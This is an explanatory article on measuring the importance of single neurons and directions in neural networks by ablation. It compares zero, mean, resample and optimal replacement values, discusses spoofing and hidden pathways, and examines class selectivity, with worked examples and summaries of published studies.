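# Measuring the importance of single neurons and directions in neural networks by substitution

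## What does it mean to call a neuron or a direction important?

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output through many small computing elements called neurons. Training sets the weights that connect them, and nobody decides beforehand what any one neuron will do. To find out how much a trained network depends on a particular neuron, researchers use ablation. They replace the neuron's output with another number, let the rest of the network run as usual, and measure how the final output changes. Morcos and Barrett (2018), in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, took the idea from neuroscience, where experimenters study the effects of damage. They reasoned that deleting an important neuron should lower performance substantially, while deleting an unimportant one should have little effect.

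Defining a neuron's importance as the fall in performance when its value is replaced leaves some questions open. A neuron can carry information that has no effect on the output. Two neurons can compute the same thing, so that neither seems to matter when replaced alone. The fall also depends on the performance measure and the replacement value.

### The parts of a network

Neurons sit in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and puts out another list, which the next layer takes in. One entry in the output list belongs to one neuron and is that neuron's activation. The full list of a layer's activations, written h, is a point in the layer's activation space, which has as many dimensions as the layer has neurons. To compute its activation, a neuron multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. In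 many image networks this function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive sums and turns negative ones into zero:

h_i = max(0, w_i · x + b_i)

Here x is the incoming list, w_i holds the weights of neuron i, and b_i is its constant.

Convolutional networks, which mostly process images, apply the same small filter at every position in an image. Each filter produces a grid of activations called a feature map. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) ablated each feature map as a whole. They use "unit" to mean a single neuron or, in a convolutional network, an entire feature map.

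The last layer of a classifier outputs one raw score, or logit, for each possible answer. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The loss measures how bad these probabilities are, usually as the negative logarithm of the probability of the right answer. Accuracy is the share of inputs for which the right answer has the highest logit.

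Modern language models, which predict the next word or piece of a word, are mostly transformers. A transformer keeps one long list of numbers for every position in the text, and each component adds its result to that list instead of replacing it. The running total is the residual stream, an idea that a course page of the Bau Lab, a university research group, credits to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Attention heads add information from other positions in the text. MLP layers (for "multilayer perceptron") work on one position at a time: they multiply the stream x by a weight matrix, apply a nonlinear function, and multiply the result by a second matrix. The neurons of the layer are the numbers in between, and its output has one term for each of them, leaving constants aside:

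MLP(x) = a_1(x) v_1 + a_2(x) v_2 + … + a_n(x) v_n

Each neuron adds its own term, a_j v_j, to the residual stream, as *The Additivity of the Residual Stream* (2026) explains. The activation a_j varies with the input, and the vector v_j is fixed after training. Overwriting a_j changes that one term, and all later layers then compute from the changed sum.

### Directions

A network may hold a piece of information in a pattern across several neurons. A direction makes such a pattern measurable. It is a vector u of length one in activation space, and its activation on a given input is the projection of h onto it:

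h · u = h_1 u_1 + h_2 u_2 + … + h_n u_n

(Mathematicians call any vector of length one a "unit vector", which has nothing to do with units in the sense of neurons.) A single neuron is the special case where u has a 1 in one place and 0 everywhere else. Morcos and colleagues define a "single direction" just as broadly, as one unit, one feature map or some linear combination of units. To set a direction's activation to a value c and leave alone everything at right angles to it, one computes

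h′ = h + (c − h · u) u

Suppose a layer has two neurons with activations 6 and 2, and let u be the direction (0.6, −0.8). The projection of the activations onto u is 3.6 − 1.6 = 2. Setting this one number to zero changes both activations, from 6 to 4.8 and from 2 to 3.6.

### The importance score

The general form of the score, as Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, write it, is a difference:

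Δ = P(network with the component overwritten) − P(intact network)

P is some measure of performance. An ablation that does harm gives a positive score if P is a loss and a negative score if P is accuracy. The score has a definite value only once the experimenter has chosen which component to overwrite, what to write in its place, which inputs to run and what to measure at the end.

Li and Janson count anything from a single neuron or direction to an attention head or an entire layer as a component. The scores of small components do not add up to the score of the larger component they form. If two neurons duplicate each other, ablating both may ruin the output even if ablating either one alone changes nothing.

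The replacement value can matter as much as the choice of neuron. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, studied multilingual BERT. From the 768 neurons in one of its layers, they took the 50 whose average activations differed most between masculine and feminine Spanish words. When they set these to zero, the model got 1% of the words wrong. When they pushed the same 50 towards their averages for the opposite gender, it got 49% wrong, and in 37% of all cases it produced the right word in the wrong gender. The push was up to eight times the gap between the two averages, so the 49% shows that the output responds to these neurons but is weak evidence of how much the model relies on them in ordinary use. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) also found that the result depended on the replacement.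 Replacing a selected set of neurons with their average values had almost no effect, but a patching test that kept the activations within their natural range indicated that the neurons were partly necessary.

A component's measured importance depends on the choice of inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a language model should complete with "Rome". Replacing a component's activation with the one it has on "The Louvre is in" will change the output if the component has to do with the landmark. If the replacement comes from an Italian version of the sentence instead, the test will detect components that represent the language but may miss those that recall the fact. A component that merely favours place names will score near zero in both cases, however much the model needs it. Kadir,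 Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, used this sensitivity to look for attention heads that help a model copy a domain name or an IP address out of its prompt. They kept only heads whose removal hurt this task more than it hurt three control tasks on average.

Heimersheim and Nanda warn that researchers easily treat the output measure as an afterthought. A small calculation shows why the measure matters. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and one component always adds 2 to the logit of the right one. The table shows the effect of removing that contribution on two inputs, one where the choice is close and one where it is nearly certain.

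| Measure | Close call: intact → ablated | Nearly certain: intact → ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of right answer minus logit of wrong one | 1 → −1 | 6 → 4 |
| Probability of right answer | 73% → 27% | 99.8% → 98.2% |
| Loss | 0.31 → 1.31 | 0.002 → 0.018 |
| Answer correct? | yes → no | yes → yes |

The component does the same thing on both inputs, but only the logit difference reflects that. Measured by accuracy, it appears decisive on one input and irrelevant on the other. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, but they note that it can also improve when an intervention merely damages a model that was confidently wrong, because the logit of the wrong answer then falls.

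A component's importance score also depends on what the ablated network's output is compared with. Some attention heads consistently lower performance on a task, and ablating them improves it. If loss is measured against the correct answers, such a head gets a negative score. Li and Janson instead compare the output with the intact network's own predictions, so a change caused by removing a harmful head counts the same way as any other change.

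### Information, necessity and sufficiency

People who call a neuron important may mean that one can read information from it, that the network fails without it, or that it is enough to produce the behaviour. Even in a tiny network, a neuron can have one of these properties without the others. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) constructs a network with three neurons that adds three numbers i, j and k. The first neuron computes i + j, the second computes i + j + k, and the third copies k. Their output weights are 0, 1 and 0. On the input 2, 3, 4, the activations are 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe, which is a small model trained to predict a property from activations, would recover i + j perfectly from the first neuron. But the output stays 9 whatever value one writes into that neuron, so its importance score is exactly zero.

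Trained networks show the same gap. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) summarises the argument of Elazar and colleagues (2021), who removed linguistic properties from a model's representations and found that a probe's accuracy for a property did not correlate with the property's importance to the task. For single neurons, Antverg and Belinkov found that the ranking method that generally did best with probes did worst at finding neurons that, when altered, changed the model's words in the intended way.

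Kadir and colleagues repeated the comparison on five recent language models in 2026. They use "neuron" to mean one output dimension of an attention head. They ranked these neurons by how far the log-probability of the right answer dropped when they set the neuron to zero, and again by how much one could learn from its activation about whether the prompt was a request for network information or for simple arithmetic. The same neuron came first in both rankings in one model, Qwen3.5-4B. In three others, the top neurons were different but belonged to the same head, though one of the three, Qwen3-8B, had only one candidate head. In Qwen3.5-9B, the top neurons belonged to different heads. These results come from single runs, so the one-in-five rate of agreement on the top neuron is a rough figure.

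Ablation tests whether a component is necessary for a behaviour. To test whether it is sufficient, researchers run the network on a clean input that produces the behaviour and on a corrupted input that does not, then copy the component's activation from the clean run into the corrupted one. If the behaviour returns, the component was sufficient to restore it. Copying from the corrupted run into the clean one is a form of ablation, so it tests necessity.

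The two tests can disagree, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with a pair of logic gates. Suppose a component C is active only when A and B are both active. Corrupting A alone switches C off, so A is necessary, but restoring A alone has no effect because B is still corrupted. If C instead needs only one of A and B, restoring A alone reactivates C, while corrupting A alone leaves C active. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that the two effects depend on different quantities and that neither bounds the other without further assumptions. In its example of redundancy, patching in any one of several components can flip the output, but no single ablation can.

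*A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* reports results that fit this pattern. The task was to tell machine-written text from human text using BERT's 9,216 neurons, and the selected sets contained 53 to 92 neurons. For five of six text generators, replacing the selected neurons with their averages lowered accuracy by 0.03 to 0.11 percentage points, compared with 0.00 to 0.06 for random sets. For the sixth, it lowered accuracy by 1.06 points. These drops are in the accuracy of a probe with access to all 9,216 neurons, thousands of which carry overlapping information, and don't measure what BERT's own output depends on.

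"Sufficient" also has a weaker meaning here than in ordinary speech. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", in which an attention head brings "Nobel" to the position of "Peace" and a neuron combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". Copying the neuron's clean activation into a run on random words restores "Prize", but the neuron could not have computed that value without the head and both words. *Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of a protein model, uses a stricter test. It sets all but a few chosen components to zero and checks whether those few still reproduce the behaviour, which a single neuron could hardly do.

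### Two senses of substitution

An ablation replaces a unit's activation with another value. Geiger and colleagues describe a case where the result can be predicted exactly. A network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that some location inside it holds the sum of the first two. When the inputs are 1, 2 and 3, the output is 6. Suppose we run the network on those inputs again, but replace the value at that location with the value it has when the inputs are 4, 5 and 6. If the hypothesis is right, the location now holds 9 instead of 3, and the output becomes 9 + 3 = 12.

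Substitution can also mean that other units take the place of the one being measured, as in the score called representative substitution. In *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2018) synthesise an image that strongly activates one unit, run the network on it, and calculate the share of units in the layer that respond more strongly than the target. They don't overwrite any activations. They take a high share to mean that other units can make up for the loss of this one, which would make it unimportant. This predicts what an ablation would find, but the prediction could be wrong, because a unit that responds strongly to the same image may feed into later layers with quite different weights.

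## What value should replace a neuron that is taken out?

An ablation always needs a replacement value, because the next layer multiplies every entry of its input by a weight and none can be left empty. The effect of using zero depends on what the unit usually outputs. Setting a unit to zero changes little if it outputs zero on most inputs, but a great deal if it always outputs something near 11. Research groups use different replacement values, and the same unit can look vital or useless depending on the choice.

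### The replacement values in use

Let a(x) be the activation of a component on input x, and let f(x, c) be the network's output on x when that activation is set to c. The intact network's output is therefore f(x, a(x)). The table gives the main replacement values that Li and Janson compare. In it, X′ is a second input drawn at random from the same data, E is the average over the data, and π(x) is an altered copy of x.

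| Ablation | Value written in place of a(x) | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | total |
| Mean | E[a(X)] | total |
| Resample | a(X′) | total |
| Optimal | the constant c* with the lowest average loss | total |
| Counterfactual | a(π(x)) | partial |
| Counterfactual mean | E[a(π(X))] | total |
| Gaussian noise | a(x) + random noise | partial |

An ablation is total if the replacement value is statistically independent of the input. Any constant meets this condition, as does resampling, which copies an activation from a run on an unrelated input. In a partial ablation, the replacement value may depend on the input, so it can preserve some of the information the component carried.

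Counterfactual ablation deliberately removes only some of the information in an activation. Li and Janson tried it on prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which a model should complete with "John". The altered copy changes only the names, so its activations still fit the grammar and length of the original. This makes the test precise, but someone has to invent a suitable copy for each task, which is sometimes hard. To study the effect of the word "not", for example, one might pair "Paris is a city in the country of" with "Paris is not a city in the country of". The extra word moves every later word one place along, so copying activations position by position matches them to the wrong words.

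Adding noise only partly removes the original value, because a(x) remains in the sum. Meng and colleagues (2022) used noise to hide the subject of a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". They added it to the vectors that encode the subject's words, with a standard deviation three times that of ordinary word vectors. When Li and Janson repeated this on GPT-2-XL in 2024, the average probability of the right answer fell from 30.6% to 12.3%. When they instead replaced the subject's vectors with a constant, fitted to do as little damage as possible, the probability fell to 8.7%. A constant contains no information about the subject, so the noise had probably left some that the model could still use.

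For a single unit, all the constants in the table are values on the same scale, so an experimenter can test a range of values instead of choosing one. Gradients estimate the effect of a replacement with less compute, but they describe the effect of small changes, and many of these replacements are large.

### Deletion and spoofing

Overwriting an activation can do damage in two ways, which Li and Janson call deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes whatever the component conveyed about the input. Spoofing inserts false information, which may make the network respond as if it had received a different input. The false information may also contradict what the remaining components convey, so that later layers compute from a combination that never occurred in training.

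Their example is a classifier with two possible inputs and two labels. The classifier is always certain and always right, and it depends entirely on one component. If that component's information disappears, the most sensible output is 50% for each label, which gives a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. If the component's activation is instead replaced with its activation on the other input, the classifier gives the right label a probability of zero, and the loss is infinite. Both cases remove the component's original information, so the difference in loss is due entirely to spoofing, meaning the false information that the replacement adds.

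A score meant to show how much the network relies on a component's information should count only the effect of deleting that information. Every total ablation deletes all of it, so two total ablations of the same component can differ only in how much they spoof, meaning how much the replacement value misleads the rest of the network. Li and Janson prove that their method, optimal ablation, is the least harmful total ablation, and conclude that it comes closest to measuring the effect of deletion alone.

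The proof takes a few lines. Let L measure how far the ablated network's output is from the intact network's output. For any constant c, define the average damage as

g(c) = E[ L( f(X, c), f(X, a(X)) ) ]

Optimal ablation uses the constant c* that minimizes g. Any other total ablation has a replacement value C, which may be random, as in resampling, but is independent of the input X. Its average damage is an average over both X and C. For a fixed value c of C, the average over inputs is g(c), because independence means that fixing C does not change the distribution of X. Averaging over C then gives E[g(C)], which can't be below g(c*) because g(c) is at least g(c*) for any c.

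The argument requires the replacement value to be independent of the input. A partial ablation can use a different value for each input, so it can do less damage than using c*. In the extreme case, it replaces a(x) with a(x) itself and does no damage.

The theorem does not guarantee that optimal ablation measures only the effect of deletion. Li and Janson point out that if a component always conveys something strong and exact, there may be no constant that has a neutral effect on the rest of the network. There is also no general formula for c*, so they approximate it by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

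In 2024 they tested the method on GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, using the prompts about Mary and John. They ablated each of the 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers, one at a time. The loss was the KL divergence from the intact model's predictions, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. They call the resulting importance score the loss gap.

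| Ablation | Average loss gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap, median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, then, spoofing made up about 89% of the damage from zero ablation and 67% of the damage from mean ablation. The rank correlations measure how closely two methods agree on the order of the components. Counterfactual ablation is the reference because Li and Janson consider it the best of the earlier methods where a good altered copy of the prompt exists, but nobody knows the true order. The correlation of 0.907 shows that a fitted constant gives nearly the same ranking as counterfactual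 ablation without the need to write altered prompts. Zero ablation gives a rather different ranking.

In the table, the gap for counterfactual ablation is close to the optimal one for the median component, but its average gap is more than eight times as large. A minority of components with very large gaps must account for most of that difference. All of the components tested are far bigger than a neuron, and the test covers a single artificial task, so the percentages may not carry over to single neurons.

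### Two units that change places

A small example shows how the choice of replacement value can reverse a ranking of units. Unit A outputs 10 on half of inputs and 12 on the other half, and the network passes it on unchanged. Unit B outputs 0 on 90% of inputs and 10 on the rest. The next layer outputs 8 if B's activation exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The damage is the average squared difference between the ablated and intact outputs.

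| Ablation | Damage for unit A | Damage for unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 122 | 6.4 |
| Mean | 1 | 57.6 |
| Resample | 2 | 11.52 |
| Optimal | 1 | 6.4 |

Setting A to zero produces an error of 10 or 12, and the average of 100 and 144 is 122. Setting it to its mean, 11, produces an error of 1 every time. With squared error and a unit that the network passes on unchanged, the damage from any constant c is

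variance of the unit + (mean of the unit − c)²

For A, the variance is 1, and zero ablation adds 11² = 121 to it. Only the variance comes from losing A's information. The same formula shows that the mean is the best constant for a unit like A. Li and Janson note that the mean is also the best constant more generally when the loss is squared error and the rest of the network responds linearly to the component.

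Unit B does not meet that condition because of the threshold. Setting B to zero makes the output wrong only on the 10% of inputs where it should be 8, so the average squared error is 6.4 (10% of 64). B's mean is 1, a value the unit never outputs. Because 1 exceeds 0.5, replacing B with its mean makes the next layer output 8 on every input, which is wrong 90% of the time and gives an error of 57.6. With resampling, the copied value differs from the original on 18% of draws, which gives 11.52 (18% of 64). Any constant up to 0.5 is optimal and gives the same error as zero.

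Even B's optimal score includes some spoofing. If the next layer could output 0.8, its average, when B's information is missing, the damage would be 5.76. But the threshold allows only outputs of 0 or 8, so no constant replacement value can bring the damage that low.

A is 19 times as important as B under zero ablation, but B is almost 58 times as important as A under mean ablation. Resampling and optimal ablation also rank B first, by a factor of about six. These methods are better for measuring how much the output depends on changes in a unit's activation between inputs. Zero ablation's figure of 122 for A is exactly the damage done by deleting A from the network and putting nothing in its place.

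### Mean against zero in real networks

Units like B could explain a result that Morcos and colleagues reported in 2018. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tracked accuracy as they ablated more and more feature maps. Setting the maps to their means reduced accuracy significantly more than setting them to zero, and the team used zero for the rest of its experiments.

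In ReLU networks like these, a unit that is inactive on most inputs usually outputs zero, while its mean is a small positive number that it may hardly ever produce. Morcos and colleagues also computed a separate mean for each position in a feature map. A map that normally responds in one part of an image, if at all, would then have shown the same weak response to every image, at every position where it had ever responded in training. With many maps ablated together, the next layer would have received many of these weak signals at once. This explanation is plausible, but Morcos and colleagues didn't test it. They warned only that a value far outside a unit's usual range would probably hurt performance badly. Their curves describe growing groups of maps, so they don't show whether zero or the mean does more damage when a single map is ablated.

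Studies of transformers usually find the opposite. In the GPT-2 small results above, the average gap was larger for zero than for the mean. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, found the same while trying to shrink GPT-2 small. They worked from the last layer to the first, ablated each attention head, and deleted it permanently if the KL divergence rose by less than a chosen threshold. In some runs they did the same with the MLP layers. At any threshold, mean ablation generally left a smaller model than zero ablation, because ablating a component raised the divergence enough to keep it in fewer cases.

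One of their tasks was to complete acronyms, such as "CEO" after "Chief Executive Officer". With mean ablation, they could remove all but two attention heads, making the model a third smaller, and the model still got every validation example right. With zero ablation, they could remove at most about a fifth of the model before accuracy collapsed, and the results varied more between runs.

Their explanation is that zero ablation pushes later components outside their normal range. Part of what a component adds to the residual stream may be the same for every input, and later layers have always received that part during training. Zero ablation removes it along with the part that varies, so every later layer starts from a shifted sum. In that case, the component behaves like unit A. Mean ablation keeps the steady part by replacing the component's output with a constant.

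Attention heads and whole MLP layers may well resemble unit A, while single neurons inside an MLP layer may well resemble unit B, since many of them are close to zero on most inputs. So it is risky to conclude that zero is also the harsher choice for neurons in transformers.

More recently, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) did ablate neurons, in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*. They trained 54 reward models, which score a language model's answers so that training can favour the better ones. Some were trained to prefer helpful answers, some harmless ones and some both. The effect of mean ablation varied substantially more from model to model than the effect of zero ablation, so they used zero ablation throughout. This doesn't contradict García-Carrasco and colleagues, who compared repeated runs on one model. Even a method that gives consistent results can exaggerate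 the damage.

Tanwar and Atanasova selected the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on helpful or harmless data. Zero is far from normal for these neurons, as it is for unit A, so some of the effect of setting them to zero may come from the unusual value. Comparing the result with a random set of neurons does not remove this problem, because the selected neurons were chosen for their high averages and a random set has lower ones.

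In the models trained for harmlessness, zeroing the selected neurons cut average accuracy on harmlessness tasks by 12 percentage points and slightly raised it on helpfulness tasks. Among the helpfulness tasks, accuracy at picking the better of two answers rose from 17.8% to 35.4% on the easy part of AlpacaEval but fell from 74.3% to 62.3% on a set of trick questions from the LLMBar benchmark. Both scores moved towards the 50% expected from guessing, so general damage to the model could also explain the pattern, rather than a targeted effect on harmlessness.

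### Activations that the network never produces

Whether an abnormal activation matters depends on what the rest of the network does with it. In the example with two units, mean ablation set B to 1, a value it never has on real inputs, and the result was misleading. B never has the value 0.3 either, but setting it to 0.3 would cause no problem, because the next layer handles 0.3 exactly as it handles 0.

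Abnormal activations are hard to avoid even if every replacement value is normal. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses a circle to show this. Suppose the activations of two neurons, measured from their averages, always lie within a distance of 5 from the centre. The points (5, 0) and (0, 5) are both allowed, but combining the first neuron's value from (5, 0) with the second neuron's value from (0, 5) gives (5, 5), which is about 7.1 from the centre. The paper proves that swapping values in this way must eventually produce a combination that never occurs normally, unless the normal activations fill a box with sides parallel to the neuron axes.

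Li and Janson point out that the other neurons in a layer usually determine a neuron's value almost exactly. The only replacement that fits them perfectly is then the original value, and putting that back tests nothing. They therefore do not require an ablation to keep the whole layer within its normal range. Meeting that requirement would not be enough anyway, because a normal set of activations can still belong to the wrong input.

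Grant and colleagues also measured the problem in three common techniques. The first shifts activations along the average difference between two conditions. The second uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds activations from a larger set of features. The third learns which directions to swap between runs. In all three, the altered activations were further from natural activations than two natural samples were from each other. Grant and colleagues add that this alone does not make the results wrong.

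They class a departure from the normal range as harmless if the next computation cancels it. Let W be the weight matrix of the next layer and v the change to the activations. If Wv = 0, then

W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh

and the next layer's output stays the same. For instance, if that layer uses only the sum of two neurons, one can add 3 to one of them and subtract 3 from the other without any effect. The same reasoning applies to everything between the ablated layer and the output. A change may disturb several layers on the way and still leave the output as it was. It is then harmless to a claim about the output but can mislead someone who is studying one of the layers in between.

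The harmful cases involve what Grant and colleagues call hidden pathways, which are parts of the network that are inactive on natural inputs and start to affect the output only because of the intervention. They construct a network in which four activations, h_1 to h_4, feed three ReLU units:

u_1 = max(0, 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 − 0.5)

u_2 = max(0, h_2 − 0.5)

u_3 = max(0, h_1 + h_2 − h_3 − h_4)

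The network adds the three results and outputs "yes" if the total is above zero. Its natural "yes" cases are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), with totals of 0.25 and 0.5. Its natural "no" cases are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), both with a total of 0. Unit u_3 is inactive in all four cases.

On average, the "yes" cases differ from the "no" cases by (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this difference to the "no" case (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network now outputs "yes". The total of 0.5 comes entirely from u_3, while u_1 and u_2, which recognise a "yes" on natural inputs, are both at zero. The changed output therefore does not confirm that the difference captures how the network normally recognises a "yes".

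Zero ablation can open the same pathway. In this network h_3 is 1 in every natural case, so it carries no information about the input, and mean ablation leaves it unchanged. Setting it to zero switches on u_3 in both "yes" cases and raises their totals from 0.25 to 1.25 and from 0.5 to 1.5. That change is entirely spoofing, but if importance is measured by the change in the total, h_3 looks more important than anything the network uses to tell the cases apart.

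A change can also have no visible effect in the situations tested but affect the output in others. Grant and colleagues add a third possible answer and a number representing context to their network. With the altered input, the network still answers "yes" when the context number is below 0.75, but gives the third answer when it is above 0.75. With natural activations, no context number below 1 could produce that third answer. Tests that used only low context numbers would miss this effect.

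Whether this invalidates a result depends on the claim. Setting h_3 to zero does change the total, but it would be wrong to conclude that the network normally uses h_3 to distinguish its inputs. People usually run ablations to support claims about how the network normally uses a neuron.

To check an intervention, researchers can measure how far the altered activations lie from natural ones, for instance with the earth mover's distance, the least total movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another. They can also list the ReLU units that become active only after the intervention, or move the altered activations to the nearest point between natural ones and see whether the effect survives. In the network above, the effect disappears because u_3 becomes inactive again. Testing in many contexts helps detect delayed effects, but researchers cannot test every context.

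In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) ran such a check on Gemma 3 27B, a current language model from Google. They studied how the model reports its confidence in an answer it has just given. They suspected that it stores the relevant information at the line break after the answer, so they replaced the entire residual stream at that position with its average over 50 confident and 50 unconfident cases. This partly disrupted the reported confidence, while the same replacement one position later had no effect.

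They then compared the size of the shifts with the ordinary differences between cases. The shifts from this and three other kinds of intervention stayed within that range, and they were about as large at the later position as at the line break. A general disturbance is therefore an unlikely explanation, since it should have shown up in both places. Still, Grant and colleagues caution that keeping altered activations close to natural ones reduces the risk of opening a hidden pathway but doesn't rule it out.

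### The objection to a fitted constant

Unlike replacement with zero, optimal ablation requires fitting a constant to the task's data, and that constant might suit only the examples used for fitting. The usual safeguard is to fit on some examples and test on others. In the GPT-2-XL experiment on factual recall, Li and Janson fitted on 60% of the prompts and reported results for the remaining 40%, so the drop to 8.7% did not come from memorised examples.

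Holding out data does not help if the task is narrow. Suppose the task consists only of the inputs on which unit B outputs 10. Any constant above 0.5 is then optimal, so the damage is zero and B appears to have no importance. Zero ablation would produce an error on every input, with damage of 64. By Li and Janson's definition, a score of zero is correct here, since B does not help to tell one input of the task from another. But a reader who sees an importance of 0 could easily conclude that the network would work without B. Mean ablation gives the same misleading score, because B's mean on this task is 10.

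Li and Janson also acknowledge that the fitted constant might activate a mechanism that the network does not normally use for the task, making the ablated network perform better than it should. They argue that a network is unlikely to have many such mechanisms for a reasonably complex task, because keeping them would waste capacity. This is an expectation about what training produces, which is weaker evidence than a measurement. The risk also grows with the number of constants. When they ablate many connections at once, they fit one constant for each component instead of one for each connection, partly because the extra constants might add to what the network can compute.

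The low loss gaps can't show which replacement value is best, since the theorem guarantees them. Li and Janson offer some outside evidence from circuits, sets of connections meant to be enough for a task. Other researchers had worked out by hand which parts of GPT-2 small complete the sentences about Mary and John, and which parts choose a plausible end year for a war. Li and Janson searched by computer for better circuits. When measured with optimal ablation, the best circuits of the same size had loss gaps 29% and 42% lower than those of the hand-made ones. With the other methods, the gaps were 70% to 85% lower, even for circuits smaller than the hand-made ones.

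If the researchers who built the circuits by hand found roughly the right parts, optimal ablation's scores are more believable, and spoofing has inflated the other scores. Alternatively, constants fitted to the task could make up for parts that a circuit lacks, which would also narrow the gap between a good circuit and a mediocre one.

Fitting would be unnecessary if the network already had a value that meant "no information". Training with dropout, which sets random units to zero at each step, comes close to providing one, because later layers learn to handle zeros. Zero ablation then measures the effect of deleting a unit quite accurately. Li and Janson see two drawbacks. Dropout trains a network to spread the same computation over many units, so each unit matters less and computations are harder to locate. It also doesn't help with a network already trained without it, because retraining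 would produce a different network with different units.

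## Do neurons that respond to one class matter more?

Scoring every unit by ablation requires running the network over the test data again for each unit, while judging units by their activations takes a single run. Many units in image classifiers respond mainly to one kind of thing, such as beds or waterfalls. In 2018, Morcos and colleagues tested whether networks depend more on these units than on units that respond a little to everything, and found almost no evidence that they do. Later experiments have found that they do for some layers and some measures of damage but not for others.

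### The class selectivity index

Morcos and colleagues measure how much a unit favours one class with an index adapted from neuroscience. They average the unit's activation over the test images of each class (for a feature map, they first average over all positions in the image) and compute

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average activation over all other classes. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so the index runs from 0, for a unit with the same average on every class, to 1, for a unit that is active on only one class. A unit that averages 6 on cats and 2 on all other classes has a selectivity of (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5.

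The index misses much of the information a unit can carry about the class. The table shows four hypothetical units in a network that sees ten equally common classes. Each unit has the same activation for every image in a given class. The last column gives the mutual information between activation and class, which is how much knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the class. It is measured in bits, and one bit halves the possibilities.

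| Unit's output | μ_max | μ_rest | Selectivity | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 for one class, 0 for nine | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.47 bits |
| 3 for nine classes, 0 for one | 3 | 2.67 | 0.06 | 0.47 bits |
| 3 for five classes, 0 for five | 3 | 1.33 | 0.38 | 1 bit |
| 1, 2, 3 … 10, a different value for each class | 10 | 5 | 0.33 | 3.32 bits |

The last unit identifies every class perfectly, yet its selectivity is only a third of the first unit's. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that a unit with a little information about every class would have low selectivity. They repeated their tests with mutual information in place of selectivity and got similar results.

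The index also does not depend on the overall size of the activations. A unit that averages 0.006 on cats and 0.002 on the other classes scores 0.5 too, although it may have little effect on later layers.

### Networks that memorise their training data

The 2018 paper was mainly about generalization, meaning how well a network does on inputs it did not see in training. A network that memorises its training examples one by one should use more of its capacity than one that finds a pattern in them, so disturbing any one direction in the memorising network is more likely to damage something it uses.

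Morcos and colleagues tested this on three networks: a small fully connected network trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer one trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They shuffled the labels of some of the training images, so that a network could classify those images correctly only by memorising them. Then they set more and more units to zero in random order and plotted the remaining accuracy as a cumulative ablation curve. In the two convolutional networks, they ablated only feature maps from the last three layers. They measured accuracy on the training images because nothing learned from shuffled labels can carry over to new images.

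Networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy sooner, although shuffling a larger share of the labels did not always make the loss faster. Ablating units tests only directions that line up with single units, so the team also added random noise to all units at once, scaled to each unit's usual variation. The memorising networks were again more fragile on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

A network can fit shuffled labels only by memorizing them. To test whether the relationship also holds in ordinary training, Morcos and colleagues trained 200 identically designed networks on unaltered CIFAR-10, varying only the starting weights, the order of the data and the learning rate. The five networks that generalized best withstood ablation better than the five that generalized worst. Across all 200, the networks seemed to fall into separate groups with a jump between them, which they thought might be a side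 effect of the training procedure.

They also tried using the ablation curve to choose between training settings without a test set. Over 192 CIFAR-10 networks, the area under the curve had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy. When they used this area to pick from 48 random settings, they chose the best one only 13% of the time, but one of the best five 83% of the time.

None of this identifies which units a network relies on. The link to selectivity came from comparing networks trained with and without batch normalization, a technique that rescales each unit's values using their average and spread over a batch of inputs. Networks trained with it withstood ablation much better. Their feature maps were also less selective but carried more mutual information about the class. This suggested that a good network might not need highly selective units.

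### Selectivity and damage, layer by layer

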